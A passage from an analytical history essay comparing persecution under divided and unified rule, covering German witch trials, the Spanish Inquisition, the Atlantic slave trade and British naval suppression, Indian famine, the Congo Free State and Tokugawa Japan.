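Two centuries after the pogroms, the same region had the worst witch trials in Europe. In *Germany*, the historian Johannes Dillinger puts the number of executions in the German lands at almost 25,000, about half of Europe's total in a region with about a fifth of its people. Most took place between about 1550 and 1650. The number varied enormously between nearby territories.

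| Territory | People executed | Nearby territory | People executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohenberg | about 440 | Württemberg | about 180 |
| Baden-Baden | more than 270 | Baden-Durlach | fewer than 10 |
| Reutlingen | more than 50 | Ulm | about 10 |
| Trier | about 700 | Palatinate | none |

Württemberg had about 430,000 people and Hohenberg 15,000, so a resident of Hohenberg was about 70 times as likely as a resident of Württemberg to be executed for witchcraft. Bad weather cannot explain this gap, because the weather was much the same on both sides of the border. Germans did often blame witches for hail and frost, and trials were common in wine-growing areas where a cold summer could ruin everyone.

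Dillinger explains this by how closely governments supervised their courts. The imperial criminal code of 1532 required untrained judges to get expert advice before torturing a suspect, and it did not mention pacts with the devil. He thinks Germany would never have become the centre of the witch trials if courts had followed the code. But princes and free cities had insisted on a clause that let them keep their own laws, and many local judges ignored the code. In Württemberg, local courts had to report every criminal case to a central council of trained lawyers, who decided whether to allow torture. About a third of the people accused of witchcraft there were executed, compared with almost 90 percent in Trier.

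Pressure for trials often came from ordinary villagers. Around the Moselle and the Saar, villages elected committees to hunt witches, collect evidence and hire lawyers, and some introduced a witch tax to pay for them. In principle, a secure prince could refuse the committees' demands, but a ruler whose authority was disputed needed their support. The abbot of St Maximin, near Trier, was trying to keep his tiny state independent of the archbishop and could not risk alienating the committees. Hundreds of people were burned there. In Reutlingen, politicians competing for control of the city council called for witch trials to win public support, and stopped once they were secure in office.

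The emperor's courts were weak, but they generally reduced the killing. Suspects with enough money and knowledge could complain to the Imperial Chamber Court, which followed the code of 1532 and criticised local judges harshly. In the county of Hohenems, Emperor Leopold I ordered a more powerful neighbour to investigate the trials. As a result, the count lost the lordships of Vaduz and Schellenberg, which later became Liechtenstein.

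The largest free cities also executed few witches. Cologne executed fewer than forty, Augsburg sixteen, and Nuremberg apparently none. Dillinger thinks their wealthy councillors distrusted popular gossip and were too divided to act rashly. Yet Nuremberg's council had allowed the massacre of the city's Jews in 1349. The emperor's claim to those Jews had given the council a reason to allow it. Nobody had a similar claim to the women whom neighbours accused of witchcraft, and the council controlled its own criminal courts.

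### Rival churches or weak courts?

Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, instead blame the competition for followers between Catholic and Protestant clergy after the Reformation. Most people believed in witches, so a church could advertise its power over the devil by prosecuting them. In 1628, for example, Protestants in Wertheim asked their count for more trials because the Catholic bishops of Bamberg and Würzburg were already holding them.

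Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. More than half of Europe's trials took place within 300 miles of Strasbourg, near the centre of the religious conflict. To measure competition between churches, they counted 424 battles in Europe's wars of religion. Each extra battle in a country in a decade was associated with about 8 percent more people on trial, or 3 percent after they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them. Battles in later decades did not predict earlier trials, which makes it less likely that some slow change in a country caused both. The timing also fits the idea that religious competition drove the trials, which surged after 1555, when the Peace of Augsburg let princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism, and declined after 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia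 fixed each territory's religion.

But battles are an odd measure of competition for churchgoers. In this data, the Netherlands had 54 battles but only 369 people tried, while Switzerland had 4 battles and 9,796 people tried. Wars also close courts and ruin governments, so a link between battles and trials might partly reflect weak government.

Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France*, blame weak government for witch trials. They studied more than 2,000 French trials between 1550 and 1700 and compared how taxes and trials changed in different regions. An increase of one standard deviation in taxes per person, a typical amount of variation in their data, was associated with half as many trials. They reason that a king who wanted more taxes needed courts that applied the same rules everywhere, and ordinary rules of evidence made witchcraft almost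 impossible to prove. Local judges also had little reason to care if news of their trials caused a panic in the next town, while central courts had to deal with the panic in both towns.

Leeson and Russ tested this idea and found much less support for it. Lower taxes went with more people on trial, but not with more people on trial per million inhabitants. Their test used national tax figures for only six countries, taken from four decades and carried forward to fill the gaps. Those countries had about a fifth of the people in their trial records and did not include Germany or Switzerland. National figures also hide the differences between provinces that Johnson and Koyama used. The test is therefore too weak to show that government hardly mattered in the places where most of the trials happened.

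Both explanations could be partly right, with religious competition giving clergy and rulers a motive for holding trials and weak supervision letting them act on it. The timing of the trials' end doesn't show which mattered more, because German princes built stronger administrations after 1648, just as religious competition declined. The archbishop of Trier, for example, banned witch trials in 1652 as part of a programme to increase his government's control. But a comparison of neighbouring territories favours weak supervision, the explanation given by Dillinger and by Johnson and Koyama. Catholic Trier and the mostly Calvinist Palatinate were religious rivals, but only Trier burned witches.

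### Spain's central inquisition

Spain, Portugal and Italy had few executions for witchcraft. Leeson and Russ cite counts of seven in Portugal and barely two dozen by the Spanish Inquisition. They argue that where Protestantism never gained a foothold, the Catholic Church did not need witch trials to attract followers, because it could convert its rivals by force or destroy them.

Central control also helped limit witch executions in Spain. In 1610 inquisitors at Logroño, in northern Spain, burned six people for witchcraft during a panic in the Basque country. The Inquisition sent one of its judges, Alonso de Salazar Frías, to investigate. He questioned about 1,800 people and reported finding no proof of a single act of witchcraft. In 1614 the Inquisition's council in Madrid issued strict rules of evidence, and its tribunals almost stopped executing witches. But local secular courts in Catalonia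 hanged many more people for witchcraft over the next few years.

The same organisation was ruthless towards the people it existed to pursue. Ferdinand and Isabella, who ruled Aragon and Castile, obtained the pope's permission for it in 1478. Its first targets were conversos, Christians of Jewish descent whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. It had authority in both kingdoms, so a suspect could not escape by crossing from one to the other. In 1492 the monarchs gave unconverted Jews four months to accept baptism or leave, partly to stop them influencing the conversos. Spain's Muslims later faced the same choice, and between 1609 and 1614 the government expelled their descendants, the Moriscos, even though they had been baptised.

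| Persecution | Period | Approximate toll |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death pogroms in the empire | 1348–1350 | Persecution in 303 of 340 communities; no reliable death toll |
| German witch trials | Late 1400s to late 1700s | Almost 25,000 executions |
| Spanish Inquisition | 1478–1834 | 3,000 to 5,000 executions |
| Expulsion of Jews from Spain | 1492 | 40,000 to over 150,000 exiles |
| Expulsion of the Moriscos | 1609–1614 | About 300,000 exiles |

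The divided empire was worse by number of executions. If nearly all the German witch trials took place within a century, in a population of about 12 million, they killed about 2 people per 100,000 a year. The Spanish Inquisition killed between 0.1 and 0.2 per 100,000 a year over its whole existence. The averages don't show how heavily the deaths in both places fell on particular groups. The Inquisition killed perhaps 2,000 people before 1530, most of them conversos. It also ruined far more people than it killed, through prison, confiscation and public disgrace.

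War was much deadlier than the witch trials or the pogroms. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 with a revolt in Bohemia against Habsburg rule, and the empire may have lost 15 to 20 percent of its population, mostly to disease and hunger. If the whole loss came from extra deaths, they averaged 500 to 670 per 100,000 people a year over thirty years.

Persecution in Spain was more complete and lasted longer than in the empire. Nuremberg let Jews return in 1352, three years after the massacre, though it expelled them again in 1499. Some Jewish communities survived elsewhere in the empire throughout these centuries, because no single ruler could expel them from all of it. Spain had no open Jewish community for more than three hundred years. Outside force helped end the Inquisition. Napoleon abolished it after invading Spain in 1808, the restored Spanish king revived it in 1814, and the government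 closed it in 1834.

### Where the exiles went

Many Jews expelled from German cities did not have to go far. *German Lands*, from the Center for Online Judaic Studies (COJS), describes how some found shelter in villages under petty lords, while others left for eastern Europe or Italy. King Casimir of Poland had protected Jews during the plague, and large numbers moved to Poland after the pogroms. Like the Huguenots later, they benefited because foreign rulers wanted them. But they often lost their homes and businesses, and people caught in a massacre had no time to leave.

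Exile from Spain was more dangerous because neighbouring Catholic rulers were less willing to disagree with Spain. Many Jews went to Portugal, whose king charged them for entry and enslaved some who could not pay. In 1496 his successor agreed to expel the Jews so that he could marry Ferdinand and Isabella's daughter. He then forced most of them to accept baptism in 1497 so that he could keep them in Portugal as Christians. A mob in Lisbon killed perhaps 2,000 of these converts and their families in 1506. Navarre, another refuge, expelled its Jews in 1498. The exiles who reached the Ottoman Empire were generally much safer, and Salonica (now Thessaloniki, in Greece) became one of the largest Jewish cities in the world. Having several states to flee to helped most when one of them had a different religion and was too strong for Spain to influence.

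People accused of witchcraft could rarely escape. Most were poor women whose neighbours had accused them, and judges could treat flight as a sign of guilt. A few wealthy families did better. Relatives of the accused in Bamberg fled to Nuremberg and appealed to the emperor, whose orders helped to end the Bamberg trials in 1631, after hundreds of people had died.

### Many rulers, or many claims to one person

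A region can have many rulers while each person in it answers to only one. Württemberg and the Palatinate were separate states, but each firmly controlled its own courts. In contrast, both the emperor and the archbishop had claims on the Jews of Trier, and the villagers of St Maximin lived under an abbot whose right to rule was in doubt. Division exposed people to violence in Trier and St Maximin because nobody had both the power to protect them and enough reason to do so.

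This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict with Scheidel and Mokyr. Their argument depends on separate states, so that a persecuted person can leave one for another. Finley and Koyama's evidence is about people subject to several authorities at once, and having more than one lord may not make a person any safer.

Jews found protection in Fürth, a small town near Nuremberg, even though three authorities disputed control of it. From 1528 the margrave of Ansbach and the cathedral provost of Bamberg each admitted Jewish families under their own protection and collected payments from them. Nuremberg, the third authority, objected but could not stop them. The lords were rivals for the town, but each family had a particular protector who would lose money if it left. Fürth's Jewish community became one of the largest in southern Germany.

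A ruler with undisputed authority could protect people, but he could just as easily use that authority against them. Finley and Koyama acknowledge that powerful centralised states have exterminated minorities, particularly in the twentieth century. The financial motive for protecting Jews in their model could also disappear. Edward I of England had a far more secure claim to tax his Jewish subjects than Charles IV had in most of the empire. He taxed them until they had little left, and in 1290 he expelled them all while Parliament granted him a large new tax on everyone else.

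## The Atlantic slave trade: rival empires and British naval supremacy

A Huguenot could escape the king of France by reaching Berlin, where the ruler wanted him, but rivalries between European rulers did not help Africans on slave ships, because most of the states with Atlantic fleets took part in the slave trade. Their merchants took about 12.5 million people from Africa between 1501 and 1866. In 1807 Britain, which had the strongest navy in the world, banned its own slave trade, and it spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' trade. At sea it was a hegemon, a state strong enough to set rules for others without ruling them directly. The history of the trade is therefore evidence of both how rival states treated outsiders and how far one dominant state could stop them.

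### Rivalry and overseas conquest

Scheidel traces Europe's overseas conquests, like its later growth, to its political division. As Koyama summarises the argument, competition mattered because it gave each king a reason to send men and ships abroad before a rival did. Europe's closeness to America mattered little, because by the late fifteenth century its sailors would have attempted longer voyages even if America had been farther away. Small trading states such as Genoa, themselves products of division, supplied much of the skill in shipbuilding and navigation. The Roman Empire, by contrast, used its professional navy to patrol and hunt pirates rather than to look for new trade routes.

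This explains the conquests better than the slavery. Rome enslaved people on a huge scale after it had beaten its main rivals, and for over a thousand years merchants took African captives across the Sahara and the Indian Ocean, often to large Muslim empires. David Eltis's *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* (2007) starts from the demand for labour. Europeans wanted sugar, but disease had killed most of the Native Americans who might have grown it, and too few free Europeans were willing to go. Enslaving people in Europe would have been much cheaper than sailing to Africa for them, but no European power seriously considered it. By then Europeans would not enslave each other, even when their governments were at war, but they agreed that they could enslave Africans. As with judicial torture, this shared belief affected the victims more than the number of governments did.

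Africa was divided too, and few Africans thought of themselves as one people, so kings and merchants sold captives from other societies. One kingdom could not stop the trade by refusing to sell. Benin, in what is now Nigeria, banned the export of male captives for much of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and European ships bought from its neighbours instead.

### The carriers and the dead

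SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database of voyages, gives estimates of how many people left Africa under each flag.

| People embarked (thousands) | Portugal and Brazil | Britain | France | Spain | Netherlands | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1601–1625 | 268 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 2 | 0 | 353 |
| 1651–1675 | 245 | 122 | 7 | 13 | 101 | 1 | 488 |
| 1751–1775 | 529 | 832 | 326 | 4 | 132 | 102 | 1,925 |
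| 1776–1800 | 673 | 749 | 433 | 6 | 41 | 107 | 2,009 |
| 1801–1825 | 1,161 | 284 | 136 | 168 | 3 | 126 | 1,877 |
| 1826–1850 | 1,300 | 0 | 68 | 401 | 0 | 2 | 1,771 |
| All years | 5,848 | 3,259 | 1,381 | 1,062 | 554 | 416 | 12,521 |

Portugal and Spain ran almost all of the trade until the Dutch attacked their colonies. The Dutch invaded the sugar region of Brazil in 1630 and in 1641 captured Luanda, the main Portuguese slave port in Angola. Britain and France then built up their own fleets and plantations. In 1713, at the end of a war with France and Spain, Britain won the contract to supply Spain's colonies with slaves. British ships carried more captives than any other country's from the second quarter of the eighteenth century until 1800.

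Rivals also copied each other's methods. In *Atlantic Cataclysm* (2025), Eltis calls the Portuguese the most efficient slave traders, and by the nineteenth century all the other slave-trading nations had adopted the Portuguese way of organising shipping. Traders profited only from captives who survived, and this method probably saved some lives by shortening the time captives spent on board. It also made the trade cheaper to run.

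About 10.7 million people survived the voyage, according to SlaveVoyages, and roughly 1.8 million died on the way. Crews chained the men for long periods and kept everyone naked and packed together for an average of two months. Disease caused most of the deaths. Eltis puts the usual death rate at 12 to 13 percent. At that rate, about 10,000 people a year died at sea between 1751 and 1800. If the parts of Africa the captives came from had 25 million people, which is a guess, that is about 40 deaths per 100,000 people a year. This rate excludes deaths in slave raids, on the march to the coast and on the plantations.

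Captives fought back on about one voyage in ten. Eltis thinks the cost of guarding against revolts kept many more people from being shipped, and that traders avoided the parts of the coast where revolts were most common.

### Why one country could not end the trade

A state that left the trade could expect its rivals to take over its business. With fewer buyers on the African coast, captives became cheaper for those who remained. Planters who could no longer import enslaved workers also lost ground to competitors who could. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 percent in the 35 years after Britain banned the trade, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent.

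The shipping figures show a similar shift. Between 1776–1800 and 1826–1850, the number of people carried by British, French, Dutch, American and Danish ships fell by about 1.26 million. The number carried under the Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish flags rose by about 1.02 million, or four-fifths of that decline. Part of this increase came from growing demand for coffee and from the revolution in Haiti, which had removed the largest sugar producer from the market. Many captains also changed flags. Although several of the biggest carriers had left the trade, the total number of people carried had fallen by only 12 percent.

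In 1792 Denmark became the first European slave-trading state to ban the trade, by a decree that took effect in 1803. Philip Morgan (2010), in *Ending the Slave Trade*, explains that Danish officials expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then press other countries to do the same. The minister behind the decree was also the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies. Denmark gave up little, because the trade hardly mattered to its economy.

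### How Britain enforced its ban

Britain relied first on its navy to suppress the slave trade. It kept fewer than ten ships on anti-slavery patrol off West Africa before 1835, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that these patrols took up over 14 percent of the fleet at their peak. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships.

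In peacetime, however, international law did not allow a British captain to search a foreign merchant ship without its government's consent. Britain therefore negotiated treaties that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships. The stronger treaties also let a court condemn a ship that was fitted out for slaves but had none on board. Without that rule, the navy had to wait until the captives were in the hold. Spain accepted a treaty with this rule in 1835. But a slaver could still switch to the flag of a country that had refused a treaty, and for decades that was often the American flag.

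Many of the captured ships went before mixed courts, which had judges from Britain and the other country and sat in ports such as Freetown, Havana and Rio de Janeiro. Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues (2014), in *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century*, count 567 ships condemned by the mixed courts and 84,700 people freed, most of them in Freetown. British naval courts, which needed no foreign judge, freed another 75,600.

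Britain also paid for cooperation. It gave Spain £400,000 under a treaty of 1817. It gave Portugal £300,000 and relief from a loan in return for limits on its slave trade. Neither payment worked well. The Spanish king used the money to buy Russian warships, and the slave trade to Cuba grew.

When money failed, Britain used force against weak states. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's permission, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. An act of 1845 authorised similar searches of Brazilian ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and pursued slavers inland. Brazil passed an effective ban on the slave trade that September.

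Britain was more careful with strong countries. It dropped a claim to inspect ships flying the American flag in 1841, and stopped operations in Cuban waters in 1858 because it feared the United States might seize the island. France suspended its search treaty in 1845 after British seizures angered the French public. Britain could enforce its rule only on countries that could not hurt it, whereas a singleton would not have faced such resistance.

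### What the campaign cost, and why Britain kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. For comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 percent of their income in aid without commercial strings between 1975 and 1996.

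The headline figure includes only 0.05 percent of national income for patrols, courts and diplomacy. Another 0.09 percent was the £20 million that Parliament paid slaveholders when it abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Higher sugar prices cost consumers 0.24 percent. Most of the remainder was lost business, including 0.55 percent from the slave trade itself. The listed items add up to 1.95 percent, so the headline figure seems to leave out the 0.17 percent for lost exports to West Africa. Merchants could also put some of their ships and money into other trades, which would make the real loss smaller. Much of Britain's sacrifice was therefore income it stopped earning from slavery, rather than money it spent on a fleet.

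Kaufmann and Pape look for the explanation in British party politics. The antislavery movement drew most of its support from Dissenters, who were Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Many of them believed God punished whole nations and feared he would punish England for slavery. They also saw the planters as allies of the bishops and aristocrats who kept Dissenters out of universities and public offices. For them, ending slavery was part of reforming England, which helps explain why they would pay so much to help strangers.

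Electoral reform in 1832 gave Dissenters power. They became about 21 percent of voters, and in the elections from 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart, so neither could safely offend them. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll", in which ordinary politicians adopt a moral minority's cause because they need its votes or its good name. In 1841 a Whig government fell after proposing to let in foreign sugar, most of it grown by slaves, on equal terms.

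Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that members voted to keep them mainly out of moral conviction. The two accounts are compatible, since members who believed in the cause also had voters who did. But the Dissenters lost in 1846, when Parliament equalised the sugar duties, which made sugar cheaper in Britain and increased the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil. By the late 1840s, ships were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the highest level ever. Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge that they built their theory from this one case, so it needs testing on others.

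### Did the navy end the trade?

Slave ships landed another 2.8 million people in the Americas after 1807. In the same period, navies, courts and coastal raids freed 180,969 people, which Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate was about 6 percent of those carried off. Patrols stopped fewer than a quarter of the roughly 9,000 attempted slaving voyages, and only one in three of the captured ships had captives on board.

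Freedom was often limited. Some people died on captured ships before reaching port, because the voyage to Freetown could take almost as long as one to the Caribbean. Many who landed in Sierra Leone walked home or settled in nearby villages. But British sugar colonies were short of workers, and from 1840 to 1862 almost all of the 31,000 freed Africans who left Sierra Leone and St Helena by sea went to Jamaica, Trinidad or British Guiana. In the Americas, freed Africans often lived much as slaves did.

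The figure of 6 percent understates what the navy achieved, since patrols also made the trade riskier and captured ships that had not yet loaded any enslaved people. At the other extreme, Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 percent of the trade, because they treat the decisions of Brazil and Cuba as results of British coercion.

Eltis argues that naval action alone could not have ended the trade, and that it stopped when governments in the importing or exporting regions acted. In Brazil, arrests of slavers at the end of 1850 cut the Atlantic trade to a level last seen two centuries earlier. Brazil's new law against the trade came within three months of attacks by British gunboats, which suggests that the attacks mattered. But Brazil had ignored its own 1831 ban, so something else had changed too. Planters had recently bought large numbers of slaves, many owed money to the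 slave traders, and Brazilians blamed the slave ships for a yellow fever epidemic. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a study of the British campaign against Brazil, stresses conditions in the target country and concludes that governments should use force sparingly, if at all.

Cuba kept importing enslaved people until 1867. The American flag stopped protecting slavers after 1862, when Lincoln's government, at war with the slaveholding South, finally agreed to let British warships search American ships. Jenny Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, calls the treaties and the courts that enforced them a linchpin of abolition. They mattered, but mainly after each government had its own reasons to want them to work. A dominant navy probably brought the end of the trade forward by decades in Brazil, but it could not have done the same in the United States.

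### Where abolition began

In 1783 a London court heard an insurance claim over the *Zong*, whose crew had thrown 133 Africans into the sea. The Lord Chief Justice said that in law the case was "the same as if horses had been thrown overboard". That year Parliament dismissed the first Quaker petition against the trade. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually, after campaigners had collected about 390,000 signatures.

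Morgan reports that British colonies produced about 60 percent of the world's sugar in the first decade of the nineteenth century and that the slave trade had never been worth more to Britain, so the trade was not dying out for economic reasons. Some economic interests did help the abolitionists. Planters on older islands such as Barbados, who already had enough slaves, could gain from a ban that held back their competitors on newer land. In North America the enslaved population was growing without imports, so many planters there did not need the trade either.

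The organised movement against slavery started among Quakers in Pennsylvania. A few of them protested in 1688, but the colony's Quakers did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776. The Philadelphia teacher Anthony Benezet wrote pamphlets that reached Britain, and John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, borrowed from one of them. Kaufmann and Pape count this as foreign influence, and think it had only a very minor effect on early British abolitionist ideas and none on the movement's later political success. But Pennsylvania in the 1760s was part of the British Empire, a colony that the Quaker William Penn had founded as a refuge for his persecuted church. Benezet's ideas therefore came from within the empire, so variety inside one empire may have done more to start abolition than competition between empires.

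Disapproval alone did not end the slave trade. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown distinguishes holding a moral ideal from feeling compelled to act on it. Many people who heard about the trade were horrified but did nothing. MacAskill uses Brown's work to argue that abolition was far from inevitable. Eltis (2024), in *Abolition*, also describes slower changes, including growing unease in England about public cruelty and more newspaper reports of slaves resisting.

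The most dramatic resistance was in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, where slaves rose in 1791 and eventually defeated the French army. European rivalry helped them. Spain and Britain invaded the colony in 1793, and a French official freed the slaves partly to win their support against the invaders. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to regain control, and he restored slavery in other French colonies. But yellow fever destroyed much of his force, and a new war with Britain cut off its supplies. Haiti became independent in 1804, and its navy later stopped three slave ships carrying 808 people. In Britain, however, the uprising at first frightened Parliament and set back abolition.

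### Could a slaveholders' empire have abolished slavery?

The Atlantic had something close to a single slaveholding empire from 1580 to 1640, when the kings of Spain also ruled Portugal. The slave trade grew quickly without serious competition. Between 1601 and 1625, ships under Spanish and Portuguese flags carried more than 99 percent of all captives, and more than twice as many as in the previous 25 years.

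Critics inside the Spanish Empire had little success. In the early 1680s two friars in Havana, Francisco José de Jaca and Epifanio de Moirans, preached that slaveholders must free their slaves and pay them for their work. Church authorities excommunicated them and sent them back to Spain as prisoners. When the king asked his advisers about the morality of the trade, they told him the colonies could not do without it.

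The same monarchy treated Native Americans better, banning their enslavement in 1542 after friars such as Bartolomé de las Casas campaigned at court. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who came to enforce the new laws, but the ban survived, with exceptions. So a central government could overrule slaveholders if it did not depend on them too heavily. *Eighty-Eight Years*, a Reviews in History review of a book by Patrick Rael, describes a class of abolitions that European governments imposed on their colonies. Britain's was one of them. Most British voters owned no slaves, and the planters controlled only a few dozen seats in Parliament.

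An empire governed by slaveholders would have been more like the southern United States. Southern officials let mobs burn abolitionist mail, and a constitutional ban needed the votes of slaveholding states. It took a civil war to end slavery there. Brazil is a partial exception, since a parliament full of landowners abolished slavery in 1888 without a war. By then, though, every other country in the Americas had already abolished it, and slaves were leaving the plantations in large numbers.

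Abolition would probably have started much later in a single Atlantic empire run by slaveholders than it did among rival empires, if at all. But once it started, it could have been far quicker. If one ruler had controlled the whole ocean and banned the trade in 1807, most of those 2.8 million people would never have crossed it.

### Famine under the same government

Britain's record looks different where its subjects had no vote and no other power could intervene. The act of 1833 freed more than 800,000 people but excluded most of India, where slavery stayed legal until 1843. One colonial official roughly guessed that there were 8 or 9 million slaves there.

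Famine policy shows how much could depend on what officials in a distant capital thought worth paying for. When crops failed in Bihar, in northern India, in 1873, the British administrator Richard Temple imported more than 400,000 tons of rice from Burma, and very few people starved. His superiors criticised him for spending too much. When the rains failed across southern India in 1876, the viceroy, Lord Lytton, sent Temple to keep costs down. Temple cut the wage on relief works to a pound of grain and a small coin for a day of hard labour. Meanwhile, merchants exported a record 320,000 tons of wheat from India to Britain.

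About 5.5 million people died in the British-ruled districts, which had about 58 million inhabitants, and some estimates are higher. That is about 4,700 deaths per 100,000 people a year over two years. Averaged over all of India's roughly 250 million people, the rate is about 220 per 100,000 a year over the decade, or about 22 a year over the century.

Drought and disease caused many of these deaths, and the drought was worse than Bihar's. The exported wheat would have given two million people a pound of grain a day for a year, which would have helped but not fed everyone. If relief on the Bihar model had saved only one in five of those who died, it would have saved 1.1 million people, six times as many as all navies combined freed from slave ships.

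Criticism in India and Britain led to an official inquiry and, in the 1880s, to written rules for famine relief. The rules were not enough to prevent millions more deaths in the famines of the late 1890s. No rival state put serious pressure on Britain over the famines, and they never decided a British election as sugar had in 1841. The contrast with slavery fits Kaufmann and Pape's theory well. British voters had come to see slavery as England's sin, but few saw Indian famine that way.

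### The Congo Free State

Foreign pressure helped to end King Leopold II of Belgium's abuses in the Congo. In 1885 the European powers and the United States had recognised him as its personal ruler, partly because each preferred him to a stronger rival and because he promised to fight the slave trade. His agents then forced villagers to collect rubber. They took women hostage until the men met their quotas, and soldiers cut off hands to account for the bullets they had used. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, and estimates of the deaths range from about one million to ten million.

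Missionaries took photographs, and the journalist E. D. Morel worked out from shipping records that the Congo exported rubber and received mostly guns in return. The British consul Roger Casement published a damning report in 1904. Campaigns in Britain and the United States embarrassed the Belgian parliament into taking the colony from Leopold in 1908. The worst violence declined, but forced labour continued under Belgian rule for decades.

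## Tokugawa Japan: a unified country closed to outsiders

The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who left the emperor a ceremonial role, governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. For more than two centuries of their rule, very few foreigners saw the inside of the country and almost no Japanese could leave it, so few outsiders could report abuses there the way missionaries and consuls reported those of Leopold's agents in the Congo. Tokugawa Japan is a closer small-scale parallel to a singleton than Rome or China, because a long civil war had ended in unification, foreign rivals were far away, and people who hated the government had no other country to go to.

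### From civil war to closed borders

*Introducing the Warring-States Japan Battle Data* (Anderson 2023) counts 2,889 battles within Japan between 1467 and 1600, or about 22 a year. Nobody knows how many people died in them. *Early Modern War Dataset 1.0* (Fettweis) describes the fighting as mostly samurai against samurai, with civilians rarely involved. This probably understates the harm, because armies also burned crops and carried off villagers, some of whom Portuguese merchants bought and shipped abroad.

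Three warlords ended the civil war. Oda Nobunaga conquered the centre of the country, Toyotomi Hideyoshi had subdued the rest by 1590, and Tokugawa Ieyasu won power in battle in 1600 and destroyed Hideyoshi's heir in 1615. Hideyoshi ordered the confiscation of peasants' weapons in 1588, but disarming most peasants took more than thirty years (Moore 1988, *Japanese Peasant Protests and Revolts in Comparative Historical Perspective*, a review of four books). He also banned the sale of Japanese people abroad, but he then invaded Korea twice in the 1590s, and his soldiers brought back thousands of Korean captives. Unification at first moved the war to a neighbouring country, which could not happen if one power ruled the whole world.

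The Tokugawa shoguns mostly avoided foreign wars and cut most foreign ties. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) explains that the government banned Japanese ships from going abroad and let only Chinese and Dutch ships into Nagasaki, the one major port open to foreign trade. Foreign threats were weak, so the policy was fairly easy to enforce. An edict of 1635 set the death penalty for anyone who tried to leave Japan or came home after living abroad.

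The last large war before the 1860s was the Shimabara rebellion of 1637 to 1638, in which up to 37,000 men and women held out in a castle on the southern island of Kyushu. If all of them died, in a country of about 20 million, the average death rate was about 19 per 100,000 people a year over the decade, or about 2 per 100,000 a year over the century. In 1651 informants betrayed a plot by masterless samurai. After that, according to the EBSCO encyclopedia entry *Edo Rebellions*, the shogunate faced no significant armed challenge for over two centuries. The Ainu, who lived beyond the northern frontier, did revolt in 1669.

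### One shogun and 260 lords

Japan was less unified than this peace suggests. The shogun directly ruled only 15 percent of the country. About 260 lords ruled the rest as separate domains, with their own armies, taxes and laws. Japan had no national army or treasury. Koyama and colleagues therefore describe Tokugawa Japan as a league of small states. Moore compares it instead to the absolute monarchy of Louis XIV, because the shoguns, like Louis, made their nobles spend long periods at court, where officials could watch them and the expense kept them weak.

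The shogun controlled foreign relations and relations between domains, and he could move a lord to a poorer domain or dismiss him, but he could not tax a lord's peasants. In practice, Japan had a single government for war, borders and the suppression of Christianity, while the domains handled their own taxes and famine relief. The long peace is therefore evidence that a hegemon can prevent war without abolishing other people's armies.

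Division also gave peasants some means of escape. They could legally move to another domain once they had paid their taxes and debts, though Moore suspects many ran away instead. In the 1780s all the men of one district moved out temporarily while they negotiated with their rulers.

### Protest, punishment and famine

Most lords took 40 to 60 percent of the rice crop. Open peasant rebellion stopped from about 1640 to 1720, then returned and became more frequent. The Japan Times' *Why didn't Japan have a revolution like France's* (2013) gives two counts of peasant uprisings under the shoguns, 2,967 and 6,889, which differ because historians disagree about how violent a protest must be to count as an uprising. Even the higher count averages only about 26 a year in a country with tens of thousands of villages. Soldiers usually suppressed an uprising quickly. The lord then executed some of its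 leaders and granted a few of the peasants' lesser demands. Peasants could also be executed for presenting an illegal petition.

Moore calls these peasants the most oppressed of any farming society he knows, and thinks their protests achieved little. James White disagrees, arguing, according to *Review of James W. White's Ikki*, that protest grew out of rising affluence and stopped governments from collecting more revenue. Some of Moore's own evidence supports White. Harvests grew during the peace while lords kept taxing land by old surveys, so their share of the crop fell. Richer peasants probably got most of the benefit, and many poor ones lost their land.

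Tokugawa courts tortured suspects to make them confess, and executioners crucified people for crimes such as killing a parent. The law also confined some families to hereditary outcaste status. No national murder rate exists for the period, so nobody can say whether everyday violence fell along with war.

Famine killed far more people than rebellion did. In the 1780s, cold summers and a volcanic eruption ruined harvests in the north. Samurai Archives' *Great Tenmei Famine* reports that the domain of Hirosaki lost as much as 80 percent of its 1783 crop and as many as 80,000 of its 250,000 people. In Yonezawa, which lost nearly half its crop, just over 4,000 people died or fled over about five years. Weather explains part of the gap, but Yonezawa had also stored grain, while Hirosaki had shipped rice to the cities to pay its debts.

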